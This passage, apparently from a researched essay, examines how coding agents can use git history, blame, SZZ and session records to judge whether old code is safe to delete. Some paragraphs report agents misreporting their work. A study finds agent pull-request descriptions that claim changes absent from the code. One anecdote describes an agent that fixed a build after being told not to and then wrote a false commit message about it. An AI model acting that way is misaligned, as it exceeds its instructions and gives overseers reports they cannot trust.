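But the same record can show that a fallback is recent and arbitrary. Suppose that an agent gave the photo service a new index format on Monday, and that on Tuesday a developer asked for a different one:

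```
$ git log --format='%h %as %s' -- index_format.py
a93e1f7 2026-03-10 Use index format v2, fall back to v1
6c20d4b 2026-03-09 Add index format v1

$ git tag --contains 6c20d4b
```

The second command lists the tagged releases that include the version 1 format, and it prints nothing. If the service deploys only tagged releases, no customer has a version 1 file and an agent can remove the fallback. The agent couldn't learn that from the current code, which contains a working version 1 reader and no dates. It should check that its clone has the repository's tags, because the command would also print nothing in a clone without them.

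Excessive respect for old code may not be the main reason that agents keep it, either. Ebrahimi and colleagues built 200 further tasks in which the model received a whole file and only had to delete code. An explicit instruction to delete without workarounds raised or lowered success rates by at most 2.5 points, while marking the exact lines to delete raised them by 6.5 to 31.5 points. The difficulty seems to have been identifying where the deletion should end. Nobody seems to have tested whether the diff that introduced a feature would help. It shows which lines were added together, so it could identify some of the lines to delete, though not those that later commits added.

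Simply pushing agents to delete more risks removing code that is still needed. In *RepoClean*, all seven models broke passing tests, doing so in 115 of the 791 runs where this was possible. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 deletion examples to a small model's training, the share of deletion tasks in which it left required deletions undone fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but the share in which it deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%.

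A variant of *RepoClean* could test whether checking history makes agents leave obsolete code in place. Yuan and colleagues replaced each project's history with a single commit, so their agents had no earlier commits to consult. Restoring the real history would give away the answer, because it includes the commits that deleted the old code. A researcher could instead keep the history up to the older version and then add one commit containing all the later changes except those deletions. Blame would then show the obsolete lines with their original dates and messages. If agents with this history deleted less of the obsolete code than agents without it, the skeptics would be right. If they deleted more without breaking more tests, checking history would help reduce the buildup of obsolete code.

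### Who gains when nobody recorded the reason

A rule against removing anything until someone finds its purpose most protects the lines whose purpose nobody wrote down. If Mara had written only "fix" when she added the delay, no agent could satisfy the rule, and the delay might stay forever. The rule therefore rewards projects and authors for leaving purposes unrecorded. Context files keep growing for much the same reason, as Chakrabarti argues.

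The status quo also has the advantage that its harms are hard to see. A bad deletion can cause an outage that somebody traces to a commit, but nobody files a bug report about a useless retry that wastes a little time whenever someone reads or tests the function. Reviewers who hear only about outages will tend to keep too much code.

One way to check for this bias is to ask whether anyone would add the line today if it weren't there. Nobody would add the retries, but someone who didn't know about the flush thread wouldn't add the delay either. The question is therefore useful only after somebody has looked for the reason for the line.

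Defenders of Chesterton's fence can fairly answer that it permits removal once the reason is known and no longer applies. That covers documented code, but for other code they need to say when the agent may stop searching and act without knowing the reason. Suppose *p* is the chance that a line with no discoverable reason still matters, *L* is the cost of the failure if a line that matters is removed, and *K* is the cost of keeping the line. Removal is cheaper on average when *pL* < *K*. If a failure costs $5,000 and keeping the line costs $20 over its lifetime, the agent should remove the line when *p* is below 0.4%. In payment code, where *L* might be a thousand times larger, it should almost always leave the line alone. These figures are made up, but they show that a single default for a whole project is probably a mistake.

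Much of this dispute is about the size of *p*, which a large company could measure. It could take a random sample of lines with neither a test nor a recorded reason, remove each in a copy of the service that receives duplicated traffic, and count the removals that break something people want. A rate of one in a thousand would support the essay's rule for most code, and one in twenty would support Chesterton's fence. The trial would have to run long enough to catch rare events, since the fault in Mara's case took days to show up.

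Measurement can't settle who should do the work. The essay expects whoever wants a behavior to last to write a test for it, while Chesterton's fence puts the burden on whoever wants to remove the behavior. That seems unfair when the author was an agent that spent only seconds on it. A project could compromise by setting a date after which new code with neither a test nor a recorded reason is no longer presumed worth keeping. Older code would stay protected, and contributors would no longer benefit from leaving out their reasons.

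### When the reason is in the session

Running blame on agent-written code often returns the name of a colleague who only approved the change. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* argues that the reasoning is in the agent's session, with its prompts, dead ends and corrections, and that teams lose it when the session ends. The essay's author, who works on Polygraph, a product that captures sessions, claims that Git history holds only what changed and when. This overlooks commit messages like Mara's. For the retries, though, the session may be the only record that the developer asked for reliability in general and the agent chose five attempts itself.

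Git AI, an open-source Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, links lines of code to the agent sessions that produced them. After each edit, the agent's harness calls a command that marks the new lines as the agent's. When the developer commits, Git AI attaches a note mapping line ranges to sessions, and it rewrites the note if a rebase or squash replaces the commit. The sessions stay outside Git. Git AI's changelog describes a later version that links each line to the exact tool call that produced it. Cunniffe's *Keep the prompts* gives the example of a function that rebuilt a list of colors and looked like overkill. The reason for it was in the prompt. Users choose their own editor themes, so the colors have to be readable against any background.

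In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) consider a whole session too broad a unit, because it may cover unrelated tasks, and a single prompt too narrow, because it may be just "go ahead". Their tool groups the prompt that triggered an edit, the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting changes into a Tasklet. With Claude Code and Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning, so it can lose the start of a long discussion. Tracybot saves hidden snapshots around each agent edit, uses them to trace lines to Tasklets, and links them to the commit with a Git note. A developer who clicks a line sees the full conversation and any earlier Tasklets that changed it. A separate list includes Tasklets whose lines no longer exist, which `git blame` can't show.

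Albu and colleagues evaluated the Tasklet by asking people what they thought of its design. After a focus group of seven, they surveyed 24 people, 19 of whom had at most two years of professional experience. On a six-point scale, 21 of the 24 rated it at least four as a clear way to represent a developer's intent. The respondents judged screenshots without using the tool, and the study didn't test whether people or agents make better changes with it.

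Reading such records would take far more effort than reading commit messages. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyzes a release of SWE-chat with 2,692,480 transcript turns and 14,459 commits, or about 186 turns per commit. Storage is a smaller problem, at least for one person. *Soei* (2026) fits five months of a developer's agent activity into a 15.2 MB log. Summaries are shorter, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written ones abbreviated or obscured what the agent had decided. Search may be a better option. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example that retrieves five turns around a decision, about 1,500 tokens, but one example doesn't show how often the search finds the right turns.

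Privacy may be the harder problem. *Soei* found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions, partly because agents repeated them in messages and commands. Its filter removed them before saving the log, and Git AI also scans for secrets. Filtering doesn't prevent surveillance, which some of Tracybot's survey participants feared. According to its changelog, Git AI has dashboards that show team leads usage patterns and live activity, and only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. Git AI's *Prompt + Context Store* instead describes access for any engineer who can read the repository. The stricter policy protects developers better, but it could leave a colleague's agent with only a summary.

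Session records are also history, with dates and links to commits, so their value is a reason to read more than commit messages. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes putting prompts and the model's reasoning into the message itself, while Stetsenko's Lore keeps only the decision and its constraints. Researchers could test where the reasons for code are recorded by taking odd lines whose purpose the maintainers can confirm and looking for that purpose in the code and tests, the commit messages and the sessions. They could then give agents each source, with the same limit on reading, and ask which lines to delete. The sample should include lines like the retries, because a good record should also help an agent recognize when a line never had much of a reason.

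## How accurately history identifies causes and reasons

Someone who looks up the delay in `uploads.py` may want to know which commit caused the zero-size files, or why the delay is there. Anyone can check whether a commit caused the files by running the code before and after it. The reason for the delay depends on what Mara was thinking, which is in the record only because she wrote it down. Researchers have tested version history for both purposes and found it much better for identifying causes than reasons.

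### How SZZ traces a fault

Researchers usually look for causes with SZZ, a method from 2005 that takes its name from its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It starts from a bug fix and works back to the bug-inducing commit, the one that introduced the fault. In Git, the steps are:

1. Find the commits that fix bugs, by matching commit messages to bug reports.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or changed.
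3. Run `git blame` on those lines in the version just before the fix. The commits it returns are the suspects.
4. Drop suspects that can't be responsible, such as commits made after somebody reported the bug.

The method assumes that a fix removes the lines that caused the fault, which fails in the photo service for two reasons. Mara's revert only added a line, so step 2 produces an empty list. Blame also can't return Tom's commit, because that commit only removed a line.

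In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured how often bug fixes in the Linux kernel remove no lines and how often the commits that caused the bugs add none. Since 2013, kernel developers who fix a bug have named the commit that caused it in a "Fixes:" line, which reviewers see along with the patch. In 76,046 pairs of fix and cause, more than 17% of the fixes removed no lines. Only 0.7% of the bug-inducing commits added none, so bugs caused purely by deleting code seem to be rare in the kernel.

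Blame can also return the wrong commit, such as a reformatting or a refactoring (a reorganization that leaves behavior unchanged). Worse, the fault may come from a different file. In the kernel data, over 13% of bug-inducing commits shared no file with the fix. One changed a constant that several files used. Each of those files then needed a unit conversion, but the developer missed one file. The later fix added the conversion to that file, whose history doesn't include the change to the constant.

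Lyu and colleagues examined 17,552 fixes that had lines to trace but whose cause SZZ had missed. Repeating blame from each suspect commit to the one before it, back to the line's first appearance, found the cause in 17.7% of them. Of the remaining causes, 34.6% were in the history of the changed function, which `git log -L` prints, 27.5% were elsewhere in the file's history, and 37.9% were outside the file's history. An agent could therefore read every past commit to the affected file and still miss the cause of almost a third of the 17,552 fixes.

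### An agent that chooses its own search

To score a method like this, researchers use precision, the share of the commits it returns that are right, and recall, the share of the true causes that it finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In October 2026, Kondo and colleagues tested SZZ and several newer methods on 79 bug fixes from 70 Java repositories. Basic SZZ returned 186 commits, of which 52 were right, giving a precision of 0.280, a recall of 0.658 (52 of 79) and an F1 of 0.392. For someone relying on blame, the returned commits would have included the right one in about two cases out of three, but most of them would have been wrong.

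The 79 cases came from an existing collection of bug fixes in which developers had identified the commit that introduced the bug. Kondo and colleagues deleted those references from the commit messages, and in 32 cases they found other clues, such as a developer apologizing for the mistake. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, a copy of each repository that ended at the fix, a shell with no network connection, and a short prompt that asked for the cause without saying how to search. They ran each case three times.

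Its closest competitors were two agents with more guidance. Simple-SZZ-Agent, which Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, developed, gives Claude Code a folder of all past commits to the files that the fix changed. AgentSZZ, from Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSZZ*, gives a model five git tools and advises it to start with blame. All three ran on Sonnet 5:

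| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after relabelling | Cost per search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 | not rescored | no model cost | not reported |
| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.806 | $0.137 | 33 s |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.826 | $0.266 | 81 s |
| Claude Code, free to search | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.938 | $0.166 | 50 s |

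Claude Code rarely traced lines with `git blame`, which made up 1.3% of its git commands, while `git log` and `git show` made up 94%. In 79.7% of runs, it listed past commits first, then opened the ones that looked relevant. This let it notice commits that `git blame` could not reach. Failed runs tended to involve longer searches, with a median of eight shell calls compared with five in successful runs.

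The relabelled scores come from a review of the 22 cases in which at least one run disagreed with the recorded answer. Claude Code was wrong in six of them, the recorded answer was wrong in seven, and the recorded answer was ambiguous or incomplete in the other nine. Four of those nine involved a fault that had no effect until a later commit changed how the program used the code, so either commit could be considered the cause. The photo service has a similar ambiguity. The commit that created `finish_upload` didn't make it wait for the flush thread, and Tom's commit removed a wait that had since been added, so either could count as the origin of the zero-size files in 2024.

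Kondo and colleagues corrected four of the recorded answers, dropped 12 ambiguous cases and rescored the same runs on the remaining 67, which raised the score from 0.771 to 0.938. The new score is probably a little too high, because dropping ambiguous cases removes hard ones and because they looked less closely for other possible causes where Claude Code had agreed with the record. The original score is probably too low, because it counts some right answers as wrong.

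When the test was repeated with every commit message deleted, F1 fell only to 0.751, which could be chance in a sample this small. But Claude Code made a third more shell calls, took 26% longer and cost 20% more. When an agent is looking for causes, commit messages seem to help mainly by pointing it to the relevant diffs. It can still find which commit broke something in a project where every message is just "fix".

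### How far the result depends on the model

All of these projects are public, so a model may remember some of the bugs from training. Risse and Böhme tested for this with 100 Linux fixes made after the training cutoff of the model they used, Claude Opus 4.5. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.82 on these and 0.81 on older fixes, so memory doesn't explain its success. The original SZZ scored 0.56 on the newer fixes and 0.54 on the older ones.

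According to the logs, the agent handles a long history by taking a short piece of text from the fix, typically about 21 characters, and searching past commits for it. One fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, which isn't safe in code that must not pause. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. Another fix only added a check, which leaves SZZ nothing to trace, but the agent searched for the name of the function involved and found where that function came from. Costs hardly grew with the number of candidate commits, and accuracy held up to about a thousand of them, then fell to 0.72. A file with eight hundred commits is therefore less of an obstacle for the agent than for a person, provided the agent has distinctive text to search for.

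A weaker model may need more direction. Lyu and colleagues ran AgentSZZ on the small model GPT-5-mini for about a cent per search, and it reached an F1 of 0.748 on 1,500 kernel fixes. When they gave the same model a general coding agent with an open shell, it found at most 16% of the causes in any of their datasets. It opened many related commits without settling on one. Claude Code, by contrast, succeeded with free search. The most likely explanation for the difference is that AgentSZZ's instructions help a small model but limit a stronger one, though the two experiments also used different harnesses and prompts. With Sonnet 5, AgentSZZ sometimes stopped at the commit that wrote the faulty-looking line and never examined the change that made the line faulty.

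AgentSZZ also shows that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. It had rated 40 of 50 sampled wrong answers as high-confidence. Most of the errors were plausible commits from the same area of code. On kernel faults that came from a different file, it found only 42.7% of the causes.

### How often anyone wrote down the reason

A diff can show which line caused a fault, but seldom why someone wanted that line. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conducted the main older study, *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, which covers commits up to early 2021, before coding agents. They read 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects and checked whether each described what changed and gave the reason. On average, about 56% did both and 28% described only the change. The share that did both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

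These figures reflect a generous standard. Tian and colleagues counted a link to a bug report as a reason, and they accepted messages such as "fix typo" because the reason is obvious. Sun, Saha and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 63 commits from the same collection in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026). They separated the goal of a change (what it was meant to achieve) from the need for it (why anyone wanted that), and read the linked bug reports, pull requests, reviews and code comments as well as the messages.

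| What a reader might want to know | Commits whose message states it | Commits where any linked record states it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 60 of 63 | 61 of 63 |
| The need | 10 of 63 | 34 of 63 |
| Alternatives that the developers considered | 0 of 63 | 9 of 63 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

One of the commits, from the web library OkHttp, has the message "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN lets a program and a server agree on which protocol to use. The message gives no reason for the change, but a comment in the code mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and two bug reports explain that the feature could crash the program. One of the reports also discusses workarounds. An agent that ran only `git log` would learn that the removal was deliberate but not what might go wrong if it restored the feature.

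The last two rows matter most for the argument that old messages can warn agents against a change. Developers learn from a recorded constraint what not to do, and Sun and colleagues found none. Their sample was small and covered only modest changes to Java projects, and they did not search chats or mailing lists. Still, their results suggest that Mara's message, which states the fault, the mechanism and the limits of the delay, is well above average. The results also support Stetsenko's case for giving constraints and rejected alternatives their own trailers, since developers evidently don't record them by habit.

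Some projects do much better. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) covers the kernel code that chooses which program to stop when memory runs out, and reports that commit messages there almost always contain some reasoning. It counts a message if a single sentence gives a rationale, so the result isn't directly comparable with the ten in 63. But the gap is wide enough that a team should sample its own log before deciding how much reading to require. It could pick fifty odd-looking lines, follow each to its commit and count the messages that would have stopped somebody from deleting the line.

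Reading the linked discussions raised the number of commits with a stated need from 10 to 34, so it may be worth giving agents access to them. Agents would then have more text to sift. In a typical bug report that contained reasoning, only about a fifth of the sentences were part of that reasoning. Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to pick out and summarize the relevant sentences. It found 93.2% of them, but nearly half of what it picked was irrelevant. No tool can recover the need behind the other 29 commits from these records, because nobody stated it there.

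### What agents write in their messages

Agents now write many of the commit messages that later agents will read. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) classifies 2,823 commit messages from agents' security work and rates 70.4% as high quality, which requires both a description and a rationale. The figure for OpenAI's Codex was 31.3%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also finds large differences between agents. Most agents wrote worse messages for new features and bug fixes than for documentation and tests, even though later readers most need the rationale for bug fixes. Neither study found that better messages made a pull request much more likely to be accepted, so review puts little pressure on agents to improve them.

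The rationale in a message can be wrong. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared messages with the code they describe and found that agents' messages matched slightly better than people's, with a similarity of 0.72 versus 0.68. This is some evidence that agents describe their edits accurately, but a message that only paraphrases the diff would also score well while adding nothing to it.

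Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests for descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Their program flagged 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong, and the most common problem (45.4%) was claiming a change that the code didn't contain. Reviewers rejected most of the flagged pull requests, so only about 0.6% of the merged ones had a flagged description. The true rate may be higher, since the program missed almost half of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked. These figures are for pull request descriptions, but when a project squashes a branch, the description can easily become the permanent commit message.

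In PHP Boy Scout's *The commit message was the whole instrument panel* (2026), a developer describes asking an agent to find out why an automated build was failing and telling it not to fix anything. The agent fixed the build anyway and wrote in its commit message that it had added a configuration file, but the file was already in the repository. The unauthorized fix was easy to undo. The inaccurate message bothered the developer more, because people who let agents work unattended use commit messages to decide what to inspect.

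That commit's diff shows that it added no such file, which is a good reason for an agent to run `git show` instead of relying on a list of subject lines. But the diff doesn't protect against a false reason. If a message says that a line is there "for compatibility with older clients", the code may look the same whether or not such clients exist. Jiang and colleagues' example of an agent that kept doubting a correct repair shows that a misleading message can do harm even when nobody meant to deceive. Deliberate falsification is a further risk.

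### When one commit does several things

A tangled commit mixes unrelated changes. Suppose Mara had added the delay in a commit that also renamed a dozen variables and updated a library, with the message "Upgrade storage library". Blame would return the right commit, and the message would be true, but an agent would probably conclude that the delay was related to the upgrade. Reverting the commit to undo the upgrade would also remove the delay. Tangled commits also make SZZ less accurate, because when a fix contains unrelated edits, SZZ traces those lines too and flags commits that didn't cause the bug.

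People make such commits, though careful projects limit them. Tian and colleagues found 52 in their original sample of 1,649. Agents may make more because they often finish a session with one large patch. In July, *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether agents can sort out such a patch afterwards. Each of its 800 test patches combined two to eight consecutive commits by the same developer, taken from one of ten Python projects. An agent received the patch and the earlier code, without the history, and had to sort the patch's hunks, which are continuous blocks of changed lines, into separate commits.

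Lin and colleagues scored the result by how well it matched the developer's own division. Take every pair of hunks and let *R* be the share of pairs on which agent and developer agree, either by putting the two hunks in the same commit or by separating them. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the adjusted Rand index subtracts the expected share *E*:

ARI = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

A perfect match scores 1 and random grouping averages 0. GPT-5.4 scored 0.46 and GLM-5 scored 0.43. A simple rule that makes one commit per changed file scored 0.34, better than MiniMax-M2.5 (0.31) and Kimi K2.5 (0.29). Nearly all the divisions could be applied in order without conflicts, so a history can be technically sound but badly organized. The agents' typical mistakes were keeping unrelated edits together because they were in the same file, and attaching a test or helper function to the nearest edit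 instead of the one it supported.

The scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because there is often more than one sensible way to divide a patch. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which doesn't rely on the developer's division, on 151 of the patches. They undid each commit separately and checked whether each resulting test failure belonged to just one commit. This was true of 91.7% of the failures for GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% for the developers' own, so by this measure the best of the four models separated behaviors about as well as a person. All four are now older models, and newer ones may do better. The agents were also explicitly asked to divide the work, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would do so unasked.

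### From known bugs to planned edits

A history check can show which lines a commit changed, their text before and after, and the commit's recorded date. It can also show that somebody undid a change, even if the commit message doesn't mention it.

The agent should treat the stated reason for a change as an unverified claim. Mara's message is useful because she names a mechanism that the agent can check in the current code. If she had written only "needed for production", the agent could not test the claim and would have to ask somebody or leave the line alone. The agent can infer very little from a missing reason, because developers often don't record one.

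The accuracy figures for finding causes also come from an easier task than the one an agent faces before an edit. In every test, the bug was known and already fixed, so the fix indicated where to look. When Risse and Böhme withheld both the message and the diff of the fix, the F1 of an earlier version of their agent fell from 0.81 to 0.48, below the 0.56 of basic SZZ. An agent planning an edit can search with its own proposed diff, but it has nothing that points to a fault.

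Every case in these tests had a cause to find, but most planned edits have no relevant warning in their history. Suppose that one edit in a hundred would break something that an old commit explains, and that an agent catches 78% of those edits and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 edits, it would raise 78 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. The rates are invented, but they show why a recall of 0.78 on known bugs doesn't mean that most alarms from a history check would be correct.

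Researchers could use the "Fixes:" lines in Linux kernel commits, which identify earlier commits that caused bugs, to test directly whether an agent can recognize a bad change from the history. For each commit that caused a bug, they would go back to the version before it and present the change to the agent as a proposal. They would mix in changes that nobody had to fix, and ask the agent whether the history gives any reason to reject each proposal. For a check before editing, the relevant recall would be the share of bad changes the agent objected to, and the relevant precision would be the share of its objections that were right.

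## Whether reading history improves an agent's changes, and at what cost

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ordinary commit history stops an agent from making a bad change. Researchers have instead measured how much history helps an agent fix a program that is already broken. Those agents start with a crash report, a bug report or a failing test. An agent that deletes Mara's delay gets no such warning, because the tests still pass.

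The repair experiments are still worth examining because they show how much agents benefit from reading old commits, and what resources this takes, when they have a strong reason to read them.

### Finding the code to change

An agent has to find a fault before it can repair it, which is hard in the Linux kernel, with its 28 million lines in 75,000 files. Singh, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Code Researcher*, built an agent for kernel crashes. It starts from a crash report, which lists the functions that were running, and can look up definitions and search the current code and the messages and diffs of past commits. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and five attempts per crash, it stopped 96 of 200 crashes (48%). Without the commit search, it stopped 38%.

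That ten-point drop probably overstates how much the commit search helped. Singh and colleagues ran the restricted agent only on the 96 bugs that the full agent had solved, and the 38% counts the other 104 as failures, so the restricted agent had no chance to solve a bug that the full agent had missed. The full agent's results also vary between runs, so it would have failed on some of those 96 bugs in a second run.

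Another of their results allows a rough estimate of how many bugs the full agent would lose in a rerun. Raising the number of attempts from five to ten increased the number of bugs it solved from 96 to 108. If the ten attempts included the original five, the five new attempts solved 12 bugs that the original five had missed, and they probably missed about as many that the original five had solved. A rerun of the full agent would then have lost about 12 of the 96, while the agent without commit search lost 20. On this estimate, removing commit search accounts for about eight of the 20 lost bugs, or four percentage points instead of ten.

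The share of patches that edited every file in the developers' fix also fell, from 48.2% to 32.6%. This comparison seems to have the same flaw, because the published percentages don't fit a total of 480, the number of patches the restricted agent could have written. They do fit a total of 1,000, which includes five patches for each of the 104 bugs it never tried.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, tested more directly whether old commits lead an agent to the right files. They gave an existing agent, LocAgent, two kinds of memory. One was a searchable collection of the 7,000 commits before each task, with their diffs and linked bug reports. The other was model-written summaries of the 200 files developers had changed most often. To limit future-commit leakage, they used only commits older than the task and removed any whose linked bug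 report shared text with the task.

On SWE-bench Verified, again with GPT-4o, LocAgent's first five guesses included all the right files in 71.6% of tasks. That rose to 74.3% with the old commits and 76.5% with both kinds of memory. When Wang and colleagues passed these guesses to a program that writes patches, the share of solved tasks rose from 37.0% to 38.8% with the commits and to 40.4% with both. The 1.8-point gain from the commits alone amounts to nine tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

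In the projects with the fewest commits, which averaged 4,500, the memory lowered the agent's success rate at finding files from 67.4% to 54.3%, a loss of six tasks out of 46. Wang and colleagues think that irrelevant search results distracted the agent. They also see a clear link between a longer history and a larger gain, but their other seven projects don't show one. The largest gain, 16.7 points, was in pytest, which had the shortest history of the seven. Astropy, with two and a half times as many commits, gained nothing. Whether somebody has worked on a similar problem before probably matters more than the length of the history.

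Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory*, report a much larger gain on the same 500 tasks, from 68.4% to 77.8% with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Their system turns each past commit into a short record of the problem, its cause and its solution, and retrieves the records that resemble the current task. It also adds a second agent that writes tests and a checklist for the first one. Extra tests can help an agent even when it has no access to history, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the old commits contributed.

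### What one old commit adds to a repair

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, ran a much larger comparison, with 854 Java bugs and 501 Python bugs. Their agent doesn't search the history itself. Before it starts, a program runs `git blame` on the faulty lines, picks one of the commits that blame returns, and adds one of three extracts to the prompt:

- the names of all functions in the files that the commit changed
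- the faulty function as it stood before and after the commit
- the commit's diff

None of the three is the commit message, so the experiment tests whether old code helps an agent and provides little evidence on whether a stated reason for a change does.

For 71.1% of the Java bugs and 87.4% of the Python bugs, the developers' fix changed or deleted at least one existing line, so the program could run blame on those lines. The other fixes only added code. For those, the program ran blame on the nearest line of code above where the new code belonged.

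The table counts the bugs for which the agent's patch passed all tests. The percentages are relative to the run without history.

| Model | Bugs | No history | Best single extract | Solved with at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 854 Java | 522 | 545 (+4.4%) | 684 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 501 Python | 373 | 377 (+1.1%) | 463 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 854 Java | 218 | 330 (+51.4%) | 461 |
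| Devstral-Small-2 | 501 Python | 160 | 217 (+35.6%) | 324 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 854 Java | 129 | 212 (+64.3%) | 328 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 501 Python | 91 | 120 (+31.9%) | 192 |

A single extract helped the two weaker models a lot. For DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, the gains were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.12 for Java and 0.79 for Python). Shi and colleagues suggest that a strong model can fix more bugs from the current code alone, while a weak one needs the history to fill gaps in its understanding. They also checked by hand 144 of the patches that passed the tests, and judged 59.7% of them correct.

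These results assume that the agent already knows which lines are faulty, because Shi and colleagues took the lines from the developers' fix. They then repeated the experiment with a more realistic source, a program that ranks lines by how often failing tests run them and passing tests don't. For only about 30% of the bugs, its ten most suspicious lines included a line from the real fix. With this program, the best extract clearly beat the run without history in only one of the six combinations of model and language. For Qwen on Python, the run without history did best.

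The likely reason is that running blame on the wrong line returns an unrelated commit. Shi and colleagues think DeepSeek could ignore such a commit, but the weaker models tended to follow it. So the weaker models, which gained most from seeing the right commit, would also be the most easily misled by a wrong one. Checking history just before an edit partly avoids this problem, because the agent knows which lines it is about to change.

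In a few cases, the old code contained the fix. One bug was in `corr()`, which computes correlations in the data library pandas. An earlier version turned on the `pairwise` option when the caller supplied no second set of data, but a later commit removed that default. The agent saw the old version in its prompt, noticed the difference and restored the default. This is close to what a history check should do for Mara's delay. But Shi and colleagues call the case an exception, because in most of the repairs they read, the old commit only helped the agent find the right function or the change that caused the fault, and the agent worked out the fix itself.

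### Three attempts against one

The apparent gains from history are strongest in the last column of the table, but they may be due to extra attempts. With DeepSeek, at least one of the three extracts led to a passing patch for 684 Java bugs, compared with 522 without history, and for 463 Python bugs, compared with 373. The agent had three attempts with history and one without, and the study did not test three attempts without history.

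Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the extracts because they ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time and so should make repeated runs identical. Repeated runs often differ anyway, as they acknowledge. Jiang and colleagues also used temperature 0 in their repair experiment. Without history, 26.9% of single attempts with Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded, but at least one of three attempts succeeded for 40.4% of the patches. Adding text to the prompt makes attempts differ even more, whether or not the text is useful.

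Two patterns in the DeepSeek results suggest that extra attempts explain much of the gain. First, with each extract, the agent repaired 106 to 111 Java bugs that it had missed without history, but failed on 86 to 98 that it had solved without it. Two runs that differed mostly by luck would give similar results. Second, the combined lead grew when the agent had poor information about where the fault was. On the Java bugs that Shi and colleagues tested both ways, the lead rose from 159 to 213, even though blame often traced the wrong lines when the information was poor. If the lead came mainly from relevant history, it should have shrunk.

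### Repairing what another agent broke

Jiang and colleagues collected 453 patches in which a coding agent had broken tests that used to pass. Their tool, RucTangle, had a model split each patch into small commits with messages, then used `git bisect` to find the commit that broke the tests. A second agent received the commit history and the bisect result and tried to fix the regression.

The first pair of columns below gives pass@1, the share of attempts that fixed every broken test without breaking another. The second pair also counts attempts that fixed every broken test but broke others. The first two models made three attempts at each of the 453 patches, and the other four made one attempt at each of 150.

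| Model | Pass@1 without history | Pass@1 with history | Fixed all broken tests, without history | Fixed all broken tests, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
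| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

All six models fixed the original fault more often when given the history, but only four had a higher pass@1. Five of the six also broke other tests more often. With GPT-6-Luna, the share of attempts that caused a regression rose from 34.0% to 43.3%, which cancelled out its gains in fixing the original fault.

Part of the increase could come from agents finishing more attempts with history, since an agent that changes nothing can't break anything. That doesn't explain the increase for GPT-6-Luna, which left a patch in 96.0% of attempts without history and 98.0% with it. Perhaps the history led it to focus on one commit and overlook the rest of the program. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the case for history reading as a safety measure.

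It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from reading the history. Jiang and colleagues tested two other ways of splitting the patches, giving agents the commits and messages but no bisect result. Pass@1 rose by 1.9 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next with either method, and by 0.5 and 1.5 points for Nemotron. With RucTangle's history and the bisect result, the gains were 4.4 and 5.2 points for the two models. RucTangle's histories were also better organized, so bisect may not account for the whole difference. An agent planning an edit to working code has no failing test to give to bisect, so it would have to rely on reading the history alone.

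### Two good readings and a bad one

Jiang and colleagues compared the agents' logs to see how they used the history. In one case, an agent working on the command-line tool poethepoet had deleted the code that puts line breaks at the end of the help text, and eight tests failed. Without history, Nemotron attributed the failures to a call to `rstrip()`, which trims spaces and line breaks from the end of a text. It removed that call and a similar one, but this fixed none of the tests.

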